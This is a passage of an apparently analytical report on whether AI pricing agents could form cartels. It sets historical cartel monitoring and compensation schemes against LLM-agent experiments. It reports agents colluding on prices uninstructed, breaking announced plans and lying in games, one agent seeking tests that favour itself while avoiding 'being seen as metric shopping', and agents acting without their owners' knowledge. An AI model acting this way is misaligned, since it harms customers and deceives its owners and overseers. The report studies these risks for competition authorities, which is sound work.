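Keppo and colleagues' results make collusion among more than two sellers look less fragile than their summary suggests. They report price increases of 11% with four sellers and 3% with five, but they measured both from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Lee, who used the same demand formula, puts it at 1.33 for four sellers. The four agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment charged 1.63, which is 23% above that and about as large an increase as with two sellers. The formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31 for five sellers, so the five agents' price of 1.51 was about 15% above the competitive level, although it had not settled by the end of the runs.

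The second concerns a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with which Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests in five runs each. Prices were 57% above the competitive level when both firms were patient and had the same data, 36% when their patience differed, and 42% when their data differed. Differences again lowered prices, but all three prices were above the cartel price, which is only about 31% above the competitive one. The two identical agents charged so much that they lost many sales and, by the demand formula, earned only about 7% more than if they had competed. Differing patience made collusion more profitable, with that pair earning about 50% more than under competition, nearly as much as a perfect cartel, assuming both of its firms charged roughly the average price.

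#### Mixing models from different developers

Lee's results depend on which models compete. Lee tested 11 combinations of the four cheap models, each in 20 runs of 200 periods, and set the models' reasoning to a minimum. On average, sellers captured 31% of the extra cartel profit in markets with different models and 40% in markets where all sellers used the same one, but this difference could be due to chance.

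The individual combinations differed much more. Gemini agents started with the highest price and cut it during roughly the first 30 periods. After that, Gemini and Claude agents rarely changed their prices, so market prices tended to stay where they were, which was usually high when Gemini was in the market. Claude agents started lower, and DeepSeek agents answered most early price cuts with cuts of their own. When these two competed, prices settled much closer to the competitive level. The sellers that priced just below Gemini earned more than it did, which in a human cartel would have been a reason for side payments.

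Only 11 of 100 markets with GPT agents settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them. When all four sellers used GPT, prices drifted to an average of 2.62, well above the cartel price, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. A regulator that looked only at profits would have mistaken these markets for competitive ones, despite the high prices.

These patterns are less certain than the averages in the table suggest. In Lee's main statistical test, no effect of a particular combination remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Lee also expects the ranking of the models to change as developers replace them.

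Prices also stayed high when the firms differed in other ways. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm a better product, both firms still charged and earned more than they would have under competition. When they paired an agent that had received the aggressive prompt with one that had not, prices stayed above the competitive level, and the aggressive agent earned more than the other by charging less.

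The experiments suggest that firms with different aims or unequal access to data find it harder to keep prices high, at least with the models of 2025. Firms that merely buy their models from different developers may not find it harder, because each agent still pursues long-run profit and observes the same prices. Cao and Hu had suspected this. Their proposal that sellers use different providers would interrupt the retraining loop, but Lee's evidence suggests it could also bring a model that starts with high prices into a market that would otherwise have been competitive.

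### How far prices can replace a meeting

Keeping prices above the competitive level without communicating is graded *done uninstructed in experiments*. Several research groups have independently observed it, with models from several developers and in more than one kind of market. It doesn't reach the highest grade, although firms have begun to use generative AI in pricing. Cao and Hu report that Alibaba uses a language model to recommend prices to sellers on its Xianyu platform, and Keppo and colleagues note that Delta Air Lines uses generative AI for some of its domestic fares. Nobody has shown that either use led to collusion.

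A model shared by the sellers can replace the part of a meeting in which cartel members pick a price. This function is also graded *done uninstructed in experiments*, though the model may pick a price that is too high even for the sellers. The retraining loop that Cao and Hu describe is graded *not shown*.

This result is the strongest support so far for the view that agents need very little organisation to keep prices high. Public prices and a goal of long-run profit were often enough, without the chat channel that the first view treats as the main danger. The sceptics are right that the result depends heavily on the setup, but they cannot assume that ordinary differences among firms will restore competition. Whether the agents would punish a seller that cut its prices is a separate question.

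Human cartels also negotiated more than high prices. An agent can learn from public prices what a rival charges, but not how much the rival expects to sell or what market share it would accept. Sellers with similar costs and spare capacity may never need to discuss sales or market shares. Authorities could make silent coordination harder by limiting what pricing agents can see of their rivals, but customers need to see the same prices to shop around.

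## Checking that members comply

An agent that reads its rivals' prices on a public website can see a price cut almost as soon as it happens. Most human cartels found cuts harder to detect because their members often negotiated prices with each customer in private. The other members saw only a lost order, a slow month or a market price lower than they had expected.

### Why secret discounts look like weak demand

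In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that enforcing a cartel consists mainly of detecting cheating. Once the other members know about a discount, they can match it, and it stops winning customers, so a cheater has to tell customers about its discount without its rivals finding out. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100 and will almost certainly hear about at least one of 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to charge small buyers the agreed price even while secretly undercutting each other to win large ones.

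If rivals hear nothing about cheating, they have to infer it from the customers they lose, some of whom would have left anyway. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 of 1,000, instead of the expected 300, will conclude that the die is unfair.

Stigler calculated how much business a cheater could win before its rivals became suspicious. In his model, a firm suspects a rival when it loses unusually many regular customers and that rival gains an unusually large share of them, which happens by chance about 10% of the time. In a market with three sellers and 20 buyers who normally return to the same seller 95% of the time, a cheater could take extra sales worth 11.3% of its average sales from each rival without arousing suspicion. With 200 buyers,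 it could take only 3%. With 20 buyers who returned only 80% of the time, it could take 19.3%.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a market where members cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member sells too much or when demand is weak. The members set a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then go back to colluding. Nobody cheats in the model, and the members know that weak demand caused the low price. They compete anyway because, if they ignored low prices, each could sell too much and blame demand.

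The earlier worked example, in which a firm earns 10 in the cartel, 18 by cheating and 6 under competition, shows what this costs. Suppose weak demand pushes the price below the trigger in one period out of ten, and cheating always pushes it below. If the firms are very patient, the shortest price war that deters cheating lasts three periods. The cartel is then in a price war for about 3 of every 13 periods, and each firm earns an average of 9.1 per period instead of 10, even though nobody has cheated.

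### What late detection costs

In the original example, the other firm noticed the cheating after one period. If it takes *k* periods to notice, the cheater earns 18 in each of them and 6 from then on, which is worth

(18(1 − δᵏ) + 6δᵏ) / (1 − δ).

Keeping to the agreement is still worth 10 / (1 − δ). It is the better choice if 10 ≥ 18 − 12δᵏ, and so

δᵏ ≥ 2/3.

| Periods before the other firm notices | Discount factor needed | Equivalent interest rate per period |
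|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 14% |
| 6 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 12 | 0.97 | 3.4% |

Stigler pointed out that a cartel that detects cheating slowly can compensate by setting a lower price, because undercutting a lower price brings in less. Suppose the firms have a discount factor of 0.8 and need three periods to notice cheating. They cannot sustain the full cartel price, because 0.8³ is about 0.51 and that price requires at least 2/3. If they choose a price at which each earns 8 and a cheater would earn 10, the requirement falls to 2/4, which they just meet.

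Delay is less of a problem than it appears from the table, because the interest rates in the last column all compound to 50% over the whole delay. A firm that could cheat unnoticed for a year would do so only if it valued next year's profit at less than two thirds of this year's. The risk that the cartel will end for other reasons has the same effect as interest. A cartel expected to last another five years, roughly the average life of a cartel, has about a 1 in 60 chance of ending in any month. At that risk, with the profits in this example and no interest, members would keep to the agreement unless they could cheat unnoticed for about two years.

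Harrington found that most cartels exchanged sales figures monthly or quarterly. Their members probably worried more about never discovering a discount than about discovering it late.

### How cartels collected the figures

Cartel members learned some of each other's prices without asking. A plasterboard maker's sales team sent it daily reports on competitors' prices. Suppliers of industrial gases mark their cylinders, so a salesman visiting a customer could see who supplied that customer. But Harrington found that cartels put far more effort into monitoring sales than prices, because a member could rarely observe another's sales on its own.

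The vitamin makers called their annual quotas the "budget". For vitamins A and E, they exchanged monthly sales figures for each country, and the German chemical company BASF kept charts comparing every producer's sales with its budget. The makers of vitamin B5 reported quarterly at first and monthly later. In 1995, the graphite electrode producer SGL proposed a "Central Monitoring System" at a meeting of the cartel's senior executives in Tokyo. The cartel chose another member, Tokai, to collect the figures, much as Ajinomoto did for the lysine scorecards.

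Some cartel members wanted to monitor the market without revealing their own sales. At meetings on the Italian market, the makers of isostatic graphite passed around a calculator, and each added its sales to the total. Four plasterboard makers sent their figures every quarter to a consultant, who told them only the sum. Each firm could then work out its own market share but not anyone else's.

Total sales can reveal that someone is cheating but not who, and a false report can hide the cheating altogether. Suppose four firms have agreed to sell 25 units each, and one sells 40 but reports 25. The others now each have a 22% share, but they calculate 25% from the reported total and don't notice the cheating. Gyproc, one of the plasterboard makers, said that a senior representative eventually realised some competitors were understating their sales to the consultant in this way.

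Independent figures were the best protection against such reports. The makers of sorbates could compare what the Japanese members reported with Japan's published export statistics. They called the difference "grey material" and assumed it came from members' undeclared sales. The Japanese companies could not check the German member, Hoechst, in the same way because they could not get similar statistics for it.

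Other cartels used audits. In the carbonless paper cartel, an employee of AWA, the market leader, doubted the figures from its competitor Sarrió and got permission to audit them on Sarrió's premises. Stigler thought such inspections gave only limited assurance, since the surest way to learn a price is to ask the buyer. Some reports were accurate, however, including figures exchanged at a carbonless paper meeting, which the European Commission checked against actual sales.

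The heating pipe cartel was already using a computer program in the 1990s to track all bids and check that members had complied.

### The consultancy that ran a cartel's office

The producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, left most of their cartel's administration to an outside consultancy, the Swiss firm AC-Treuhand. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003), the firm played a key role in the 29-year cartel from the end of 1993.

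*Liability for Aiding and Abetting in EU Competition Cases* (Caruso and Sakkers, 2008) quotes the Commission's list of the services AC-Treuhand provided. AC-Treuhand collected sales data, calculated the "pluses and minuses" by which each member had departed from its agreed share, and organised audits of the members' figures. It printed the agreed shares on pink and red paper to distinguish them from other documents, and did not let members take them out of its offices. It kept the original 1971 agreement in its safe and reimbursed travel expenses so that the meetings would leave no trace in the companies' accounts. It also mediated disputes, advised on whether to admit new members and told everyone how to avoid detection.

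A cartel had good reasons to pay a consultancy to monitor its members. European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) explains that a member that supervises the others risks being treated as the ringleader, which would rule out immunity if it later confessed. A consultancy also has no sales of its own to hide, and members may give it figures that they would not show a competitor.

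An outside office did not stop members from confessing. Akzo, one of the founders of the peroxides cartel, reported it in 2000 and escaped a fine, while the other producers paid nearly €70 million in total. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000 because it had rarely held a facilitator liable. In two later cases, it fined AC-Treuhand €174,000 each for helping to run cartels in heat stabilisers for plastics. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company can infringe cartel law by knowingly contributing to a cartel, even if it does not sell the product.

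#### Whether one agent could do the same job

Much of AC-Treuhand's work was clerical, and an AI agent serving all the members could do it. It could collect reports, calculate deviations, send reminders and suggest compromises, and it would have no travel expenses to hide. It could also tell each member only what that member needed to know, as the plasterboard consultant did.

Auditing would be harder. AC-Treuhand's services included checking figures at its clients' premises. An agent would need access to each company's invoices or bank records, and someone at the company would probably have to grant it. The members would also have to trust whoever operated the agent.

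Anthropic has tried something similar for a legitimate purpose. It had 45 agents search software for security flaws and review each other's findings, while a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. But the researchers appointed that agent, and it could examine the code directly, whereas an agent that receives a sales total has nothing comparable to check it against.

Without human help, agents may also disagree about who or what should measure compliance. When agents running on Mythos 5 settled a dispute over programming languages with a performance contest, one of them looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Competing companies would have the same reason to distrust a monitor that one of them proposed.

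A shared agent would also raise the new legal question of whether its operator is liable as a facilitator. The Court of Justice requires that a facilitator intended to contribute to the cartel and knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, what the members were doing. AC-Treuhand clearly met that test, but the operator of a general-purpose agent might not if the agent kept a cartel's books without the operator's knowledge.

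### When prices are public

If sellers post their prices, agents can check each other's prices without an office or reports, and the delay *k* may shrink to minutes. Stigler predicted that collusion would work best against buyers who disclose every price in full, such as governments that open sealed bids in public. Online shops create similar conditions by displaying their prices to everyone, including each other.

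Agents track each other's prices without being told to police anyone. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched each other's prices, which required them to read the public listings board and notice changes. Whether they would have responded to a price cut is a question of punishment rather than monitoring.

The posted price may not be what customers pay, because a seller can leave it unchanged and offer coupons, free delivery or private discounts to large accounts. Stigler expected cheaters to use such indirect discounts and buyers to test sellers with invented offers. A customer's AI agent could easily invent offers and send them to every seller. Monitoring list prices would then be nearly automatic, but monitoring the prices customers actually pay would be almost as difficult as before.

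### When agents must rely on reports

Many companies sell under private contracts, so their agents would have to judge whether what competitors told them was true. Anthropic tested a related ability by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. The agent relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout gave false reports at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The agent could identify that scout by noticing that its reports contradicted the others.

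Newer models did better. In the routing task, accuracy fell as the bad scout lied more often, but Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85 while the Sonnet models' fell as low as 0.62. Mythos 5 therefore seems able to discount a bad source without being told to look for one.

This ability would help a cartel only where reports overlap. Members of a quota cartel each report their own sales, so the other reports do not contradict a false one. An agent would need a second source, such as the export statistics in the sorbates cartel or customers who mention their other suppliers. The experiment was also easier than checking a real cartel because only one scout lied, and at a constant rate. Several cartel members may lie at once, as in the lysine cartel, and a careful cheater would understate its sales only by as much as it expected the others to overlook. The experiment was harder in another way,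 because Anthropic's agents had no warning, while cartel members expect some lying.

#### Putting the clues together

Even without a second source, members could expose a cheater by pooling what they know. Suppose each of four firms normally loses about four customers a year to a fifth firm, and this year each loses seven. If customers switch independently, a single firm would lose seven or more by chance about one year in nine. Together, the four firms have lost 28 customers instead of the usual 16, and they would lose 28 or more by chance less than once in 200 years.

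Anthropic's "hidden profile" experiment tested whether agents can combine clues in this way. Groups of four had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts supporting the right one were scattered among individual members. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

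The weaker groups therefore failed at sharing information and acting on it. In a cartel, such agents might each dismiss their lost customers as bad luck. Mythos 5 would probably do worse in a cartel than in the experiment, where everyone wanted the right answer. Cartel members have reasons to keep quiet about their customers, and the cheater takes part in the discussion.

### Whether agents report honestly

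Monitoring would be easier if agents kept their word. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in six games, each played by groups of five agents over ten rounds. In every round the agents made a private plan, announced what they would do and then acted. They departed from their announcements between 0% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the model and the game. In the games where this happened most, the agents had already planned more than 90% of the departures in private before making the announcement.

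How often a model broke its announcements could depend on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of them in a game where diners split the bill, but only 15.3% in one where the group's reward depended on whoever made the least effort. Some broken announcements did no harm. Agents running on Llama-4-Maverick often announced they would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

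One of the games, in which agents could contribute up to five tokens to a shared pool, is closer to a cartel because each agent gains by letting the others contribute. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but fewer than one in ten by the last rounds, while Llama-4-Maverick continued to break more than 80%. After each round, all the agents saw what everyone had done. This may have encouraged GPT-5.2 and Claude to become more honest, but a cartel with private sales could not rely on this effect. When Shi and colleagues mixed models, some treated announcements as commitments and others did not, and the resulting differences in earnings lasted for all ten rounds.

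*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents misstated their plans without permission to lie. The agents were playing a game in which they competed for resources and could attack each other.

Agents may tolerate dishonesty for a long time. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes markets where expert agents sold services that customers could not properly judge. Self-interested experts consistently tried to defraud customers, but trade continued, and somewhat lower prices made up for part of the fraud. The lysine cartel also kept operating despite false sales figures. But a customer may still benefit from buying from a dishonest seller, whereas a cartel member that tolerates hidden sales loses business to a competitor.

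#### Audits designed for agents

A cartel does not need to check every report. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) starts by observing that an agent certain of an audit has no reason to misreport, then considers how to audit when each check costs money. Suppose a member gains 8 if it hides sales successfully and loses 24 if an audit exposes it. A one-in-four chance of an audit is enough to reduce the expected gain to zero.

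This calculation assumes that the member responds to incentives. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which studies marketplaces that must police sellers through unreliable complaints, warns that a language model may respond more to its prompt than to a rule designed for a rational seller. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids the problem by building the calculation into its agents, which know the probability of an audit and submit the report with the highest expected payoff. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes that agents exchange reasons that others can verify, and examines how much checking this requires when agents have an incentive to mislead.

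A cartel could borrow these methods, but researchers designed the checks in each case, so none is an example of agents deciding to audit each other. An audit also needs accurate information to compare a report with, and a dishonest member would withhold the private sales records that could provide it.

### How far agents can monitor each other

Monitoring public prices is graded *done uninstructed in experiments*. Agents given only a profit goal have read their rivals' prices and adjusted to them, and doing this more often takes few extra resources. The view that agents need very little organisation is therefore right about monitoring in markets where customers pay the posted price.

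Monitoring private sales is graded *not shown*. Anthropic's agents detected a lying source without a warning, so part of the ability exists, at least in the strongest models. But there seems to be no published experiment in which competing agents collected each other's sales figures and caught a member that had falsified them, or distinguished a secret discount from weak demand. This lack of evidence supports the sceptics on markets with private contracts. A trade association or data service could change that by publishing each firm's sales, even if the agents didn't improve, because the agents would no longer have to judge whether their competitors were telling the truth.

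## Compensating members who lose out

A cartel that knows exactly what its members sold still has to decide what to do when sales don't match quotas. Mismatches happen even when nobody cheats. Suppose two firms with equal quotas charge the same price, and ten customers each choose between them at random. The customers split evenly only about a quarter of the time, so in most periods one firm exceeds its quota by luck. A price war after every mismatch would cost both firms money, while a side payment only moves money from the firm that sold too much to the one that sold too little.

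Cartels also paid to win over members that would otherwise have done badly under the arrangement. In the soda ash cartel, according to Harrington, Solvay guaranteed its rival CFK sales of 179,000 tonnes a year in Germany and promised to buy whatever CFK failed to sell. When the German market grew faster than expected, CFK demanded a guarantee of 194,000 tonnes, and Solvay offered 190,000 for 1989. In the cartel for nucleotides, which are flavour enhancers, Ajinomoto and Takeda of Japan agreed to buy product from two Korean producers. In return, the Koreans would not compete for the three largest European buyers and would limit their own sales in Japan.

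### The 7,000-ton debt

The citric acid cartel had one of the most fully developed compensation schemes. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 December 2001* (2001), four producers met in Basel in March 1991 and set quotas based on their average sales over the previous three years. The German producer Haarmann & Reimer received a quota of 32% and ADM received 26.3%. The producers agreed to settle any imbalance through buy-backs the following year.

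By November, the monthly sales reports showed ADM far below its quota and Haarmann & Reimer about as far above its own, so Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from ADM. This worried the members because the monthly reports were supposed to let them correct such imbalances before the end of the year.

Haarmann & Reimer was still resisting when the cartel met in Jerusalem in May 1992. The chairman, a marketing executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, told it that compensation was essential to the agreement and that refusing would destroy the trust the cartel depended on. He left Haarmann & Reimer and ADM to settle the details, and they completed most of the transaction in the second half of the year. By ADM's count, Haarmann & Reimer bought almost 7,200 tons from it between 1992 and 1995.

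Some members later played the scheme down. Haarmann & Reimer said the purchases came to less than 2% of its average annual sales. Jungbunzlauer, another member, denied that a compensation system had ever existed and said the members had only agreed that the firms furthest from their quotas should settle between themselves. The European Commission rejected this, partly because Haarmann & Reimer admitted knowing about its debt as early as November 1991. But it accepted that members bargained hard over the amounts and did not compensate for every excess ton. Paying in goods could also cause disputes about quality. When Cerestar, a later member, sent Jungbunzlauer 900 tons, Jungbunzlauer kept only 96 and said the rest was substandard.

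### Why returning the gain is not a punishment

Suppose citric acid costs $1,000 a ton to make and sells for $1,500. A firm that exceeds its quota by 100 tons earns an extra $50,000. The next year, instead of making 100 tons itself, it buys them from a competitor at $1,500 and resells them at the same price, so it loses $50,000 in profit. It ends up with the same profit as if it had kept to its quota. If it manages to hide half of the excess, it keeps $25,000. A firm therefore has little to lose by overselling if a buy-back is the worst penalty it faces.

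The organic peroxides cartel wanted the price of a buy-back to reflect the underseller's lost profit, and it let the underseller decide whether to ask for one. Both rules suit compensation better than a penalty. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 was somewhat harsher. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) explains that a country's producers paid $4 into a common fund for every ton above their quota but received only $2 for every ton below it. Even this fine would have deterred overselling only if an extra ton earned less than $4, and the agreement did not specify what would happen to a member that refused to pay.

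### When the threat of a price war is not enough

*Collusion under monitoring of sales*, an earlier paper by Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), examines whether a cartel could threaten a price war instead of compensating members who lose out. In its model, firms negotiate prices privately but can see each other's sales, much as in the lysine cartel. The paper proves that if total demand is fixed and a price war hurts all members equally, the threat cannot keep prices above the competitive level, however patient the firms are.

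The earlier example with ten customers shows why. Suppose the two firms start a price war whenever one of them wins eight or more customers. At equal prices, each firm has a 5.5% chance of doing so by luck, so the total risk of a war is about 11%. Now suppose one firm cuts its price slightly, and each customer has a 52% chance of choosing it. Its chance of winning eight or more rises to 7.0%, but its rival's falls to 4.2%. The total risk is still about 11%, although the firm can expect to win more customers. For very small price cuts, the two changes cancel out exactly. A large cut would be much riskier. If each customer had a 70% chance of choosing the firm, the risk of a war would be 38%. But because small cuts add almost no risk, firms will make them at any price above the competitive one.

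The proof does not apply if every customer switches to the cheapest seller at once, because even a tiny price cut would then produce lopsided sales, and the threat of a price war could work. Harrington and Skrzypacz also leave open how well it works when customers buy more at lower prices, since total sales would then hint that someone had cut prices. They think fixed demand is a fair approximation for products such as lysine and citric acid, which make up a small part of their buyers' costs.

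A buy-back works better because it treats the firm that sold more differently from the one that sold less. In the model, each firm pays the others a fixed sum for every unit it sells. For example, if a unit costs 10 to make and two firms would charge 15 if they competed but want to charge 25, they set the payment at 5 per unit. A firm that wins a customer from its rival at 25 earns a margin of 15, but it has to pay 5 and no longer receives the 5 that its rival would have paid. It gains only 5, the same as it would from an extra customer at the competitive price. Since undercutting isn't profitable at the competitive price, it isn't profitable at 25 either.

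If one firm sells six units and the other four, the first owes the second 30 and the second owes the first 20, so the first pays the second 10. The firm that sold more still ends up slightly ahead, with a profit of 80 against 70. Under competition, each would earn 25 on average. The payment does not punish either firm or reduce the cartel's total profit.

The scheme still needs a threat to make firms pay. A firm that happens to win all ten customers owes 50. If it refuses to pay, the cartel collapses and it loses an average of 50 in every later period, so it will pay if its discount factor is at least 1/2. The chairman in Jerusalem made much the same argument to Haarmann & Reimer when he warned that its refusal would harm every member.

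Payments based on sales reports also give members a reason to understate their sales. In their 2011 paper, Harrington and Skrzypacz solve this by making the cartel more likely to break up when total reported sales are low. A member that hides a sale pays less but makes a breakup more likely. This works only if demand is fairly steady. If every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, the maximum must be less than three times the minimum in a cartel of three and less than twice the minimum in a cartel of four. Harrington and Skrzypacz acknowledge little evidence of cartels discussing such a rule. They also write that Swiss auditors checked the citric acid reports, but the European Commission found that nobody had audited them. The members could only compare the reports with the totals their trade association published.

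### Payments in business instead of money

Some cartels compensated members without a transaction that a bookkeeper might question. The sodium gluconate producers reduced a member's quota for the following year if it had sold too much. The zinc phosphate makers compensated members through a shared customer, Teknos, and once let one member, SNCZ, supply it for six months. Both methods require members to wait for compensation, so they suit patient firms that expect the cartel to last.

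#### The stamp dealers' private auctions

Eleven New York stamp dealers used cash, but in a way that left little to argue about. Asker (2010), in *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, analysed records of more than 1,700 private auctions that they held among themselves. Before a public auction, each dealer sent sealed bids to a taxi driver whom the group employed. The highest bidder for a lot won the right to buy it, and the others stayed out of the public auction. If the group got the lot for less than some of the losing bids, the winner paid those bidders. One lot at Sotheby's in June 1997 sold for $6,750:

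| Dealer | Private bid | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | Pays $625 |
| G | $8,000 | Receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | Receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | Nothing |

B's bid was $750 above the sale price. A kept half the difference, and B and G shared the other half. G's bid was $500 higher than B's, and A and G split that amount equally. J received nothing because the lot had sold for more than J was willing to bid.

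The group lasted for at least 15 years and settled its accounts every quarter. It expelled one member for not paying its debts and another because the others felt it only wanted to collect payments. The formula encouraged every member to bid more than a lot was worth to it, since a higher losing bid earned a larger payment. As a result, the group sometimes pushed up the price at the public auction, which helped the seller but hurt bidders outside the group.

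#### School milk with and without payments

In the 1980s, dairies in Florida and Texas rigged the bidding for contracts to supply schools with milk. Pesendorfer (2000) notes in *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* that the Florida cartel paid members for not bidding or for submitting sham bids, while there is no legal evidence of such payments in Texas. The members' market shares varied a lot in Florida but hardly changed in Texas.

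Theory predicts this difference. A cartel earns most if the member with the lowest costs gets each contract, but each member knows only its own costs. If the cartel can make payments, the low-cost member can take the contract and pay the others not to compete for it. Without payments, every member needs a large enough share of the contracts to remain satisfied. If there is only one contract and no payments are possible, the cartel can do no better than draw lots.

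A cartel that makes no payments between members can do much better with many contracts. Pesendorfer describes a scheme in which each member ranks all the contracts, and the member that ranks a contract highest gets to bid for it. A dairy can't exaggerate its interest in one school without moving another down its list, so it has a reason to rank them honestly. As the number of contracts grows, the result approaches the best that a cartel with payments could achieve. Texas awarded more than a hundred contracts a year. The Texas cartel's rules are unknown, but each year its members traded a few contracts almost one for one.

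#### Waiting as a form of payment

A petrol cartel in Quebec compensated members through delays in price changes. *Collusion with Asymmetric Retailers* (Clark and Houde, 2013) examines the cartel using court records of the participants' conversations. The retailers differed in costs and network size, and the stronger ones had to get more of the market. A station that raises its price later than its neighbours takes sales from them in the meantime. Clark and Houde estimate that these delays could amount to substantial transfers, and in some of their examples the transfers made cheating much less frequent.

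Clark and Houde (2014), in *The Effect of Explicit Communication on pricing*, report evidence that supports this account. After the investigation became public, margins in the markets under investigation fell by 30% and stations changed their prices more symmetrically.

### What agents have to pay with

Whether an AI agent can make a side payment depends mostly on what its owner lets it do. An agent that only sets prices cannot pay anyone, but one that also orders stock could carry out a buy-back as an ordinary purchase, without a wallet of its own. Its owner might cap its spending, restrict it to approved suppliers or insist on approving large orders. Any of these limits would probably have stopped a purchase of 7,000 tons, but a cap would do less to stop a small payment after every sale. Frequent settlement would also make trust less important. If Haarmann & Reimer's excess built up evenly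 over 1991, monthly settlement would have kept its debt below 600 tons.

Agents can negotiate purchases. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received an agent with a $100 budget. Over a week in December 2025, the agents posted offers on Slack, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They had no set negotiation protocol and did not ask the employees to approve anything.

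The agents did not handle money or goods, however. The employees exchanged the goods in person, and Anthropic settled the accounts afterwards with gift cards. The deals were also easier to keep than a buy-back, because each one offered both sides something straight away. In a buy-back, one side loses money on the purchase, and its only reward is that the cartel continues.

The experiment also suggests that agents may agree on lopsided compensation. In some runs, Anthropic secretly gave some employees the smaller model Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. Employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. A company with a weaker agent might likewise pay too much compensation without noticing. This could make a cartel of agents more stable than a human cartel,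 whose members complained loudly when they felt short-changed.

There seems to be no published experiment in which one competing agent paid another for lost sales. In most of the market experiments, sellers could set prices and perhaps send messages, but had no obvious way to pay each other. The prompts in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, for example, explained only how to send a message or stay silent.

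A simulation by Andon Labs came closer, since its agents ran competing vending machine businesses. Vending Times (2026) reports that the agents began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same busy street. Claude Opus 5 also tried to set itself up as a wholesaler. A buy-back requires trade between competitors, but the magazine describes the wholesaling as part of Claude's effort to get ahead, along with discounts and pressure on its competitors' prices. Claude broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi one. Unreliable promises are a bigger problem for compensation than for a price floor, because a seller can abandon a price floor as soon as its rival does, but a member waiting for compensation has already lost its sales.

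### Whose money it is

The executives in human cartels also paid with their companies' money, but they understood what the companies were getting for it, and an agent's owner may not. The payment immediately appears in the accounts as a cost, while the benefit is a price that stays high for no visible reason. An owner that judges its agent by monthly profit could mistake the payment for an error and forbid it, which would break up the cartel without the owner knowing it existed. The owner of the agent that receives the money has less reason to ask questions, because the unexplained payment is a gain.

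An agent has no obvious use for money. One agent in Project Deal bought itself 19 ping-pong balls for $3, but it did so because the participant it represented had told it to buy itself a present. If an agent pursues its owner's profit, a payment to the owner should still influence it, as a sale would. But if the agent cannot keep or spend money, a bribe to act against its owner would have to offer something else, such as help with its task.

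### Favours in kind

Agents might not need money to compensate each other. The sellers in the simulated auctions sometimes took turns winning, so a seller that let another win one round was compensated in the next. In Lin and colleagues' market, the two firms each left one product to the other, which compensated both without a payment.

These exchanges were between equals, but favours can also make up for inequality. In the variant of Lin's market where one firm has lower costs for both products, that firm would refuse an equal split. Suppose instead that it sells both products in every fourth round while the other firm stays out:

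| Average profit per round | Cheaper firm | Dearer firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2,178 | 711 |
| One product each | 1,800 | 1,250 |
| Cheaper firm takes both in every fourth round | 2,250 | 938 |

By taking turns, the two firms together earn about 3,190, and each earns more than it would by competing. They could earn still more if one could pay the other, because the lower-cost firm could then make everything, earn 3,600 and pay its rival to stay out.

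Online shops with thousands of products are in a similar position to the Texas dairies. Their agents could trade one product for another in small steps, so that no single trade would require much trust. They could also copy the Quebec petrol stations by letting one seller raise its prices last. Gemini did something similar in Lee's experiment when it tolerated rivals that priced slightly below it and earned more, though it wasn't trying to keep them in a cartel. Agents have yet to show that they can work out how large a favour an unequal partner needs.

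Taking turns among similar sellers is therefore graded *done uninstructed in experiments*. Compensating a competitor with money, purchases or a larger share of the market is graded *not shown*. This lack of evidence for compensation supports the sceptics where firms differ in cost, or where sales fluctuate and prices are private. It matters less in markets with public prices and similar sellers, where human cartels often didn't need compensation either.

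If agents start to use buy-backs, the purchases may be easier to find than the agents' messages. Harrington suggests looking for a firm that sells more than its usual share in one period and then buys heavily from a competitor that sold less. Such purchases do not prove collusion, because competitors in many industries trade with each other for legitimate reasons. But an authority could look for the pattern in the companies' accounts even if the agents kept no record of why they made the purchases.

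## Punishing members who cheat

A buy-back leaves a member that oversold with roughly the profit it would have made by keeping to its quota. To deter cheating, a cartel needs a penalty that costs the member more than a buy-back does. In human cartels, that penalty was usually the prospect of aggressive pricing.

### Threats in the case records

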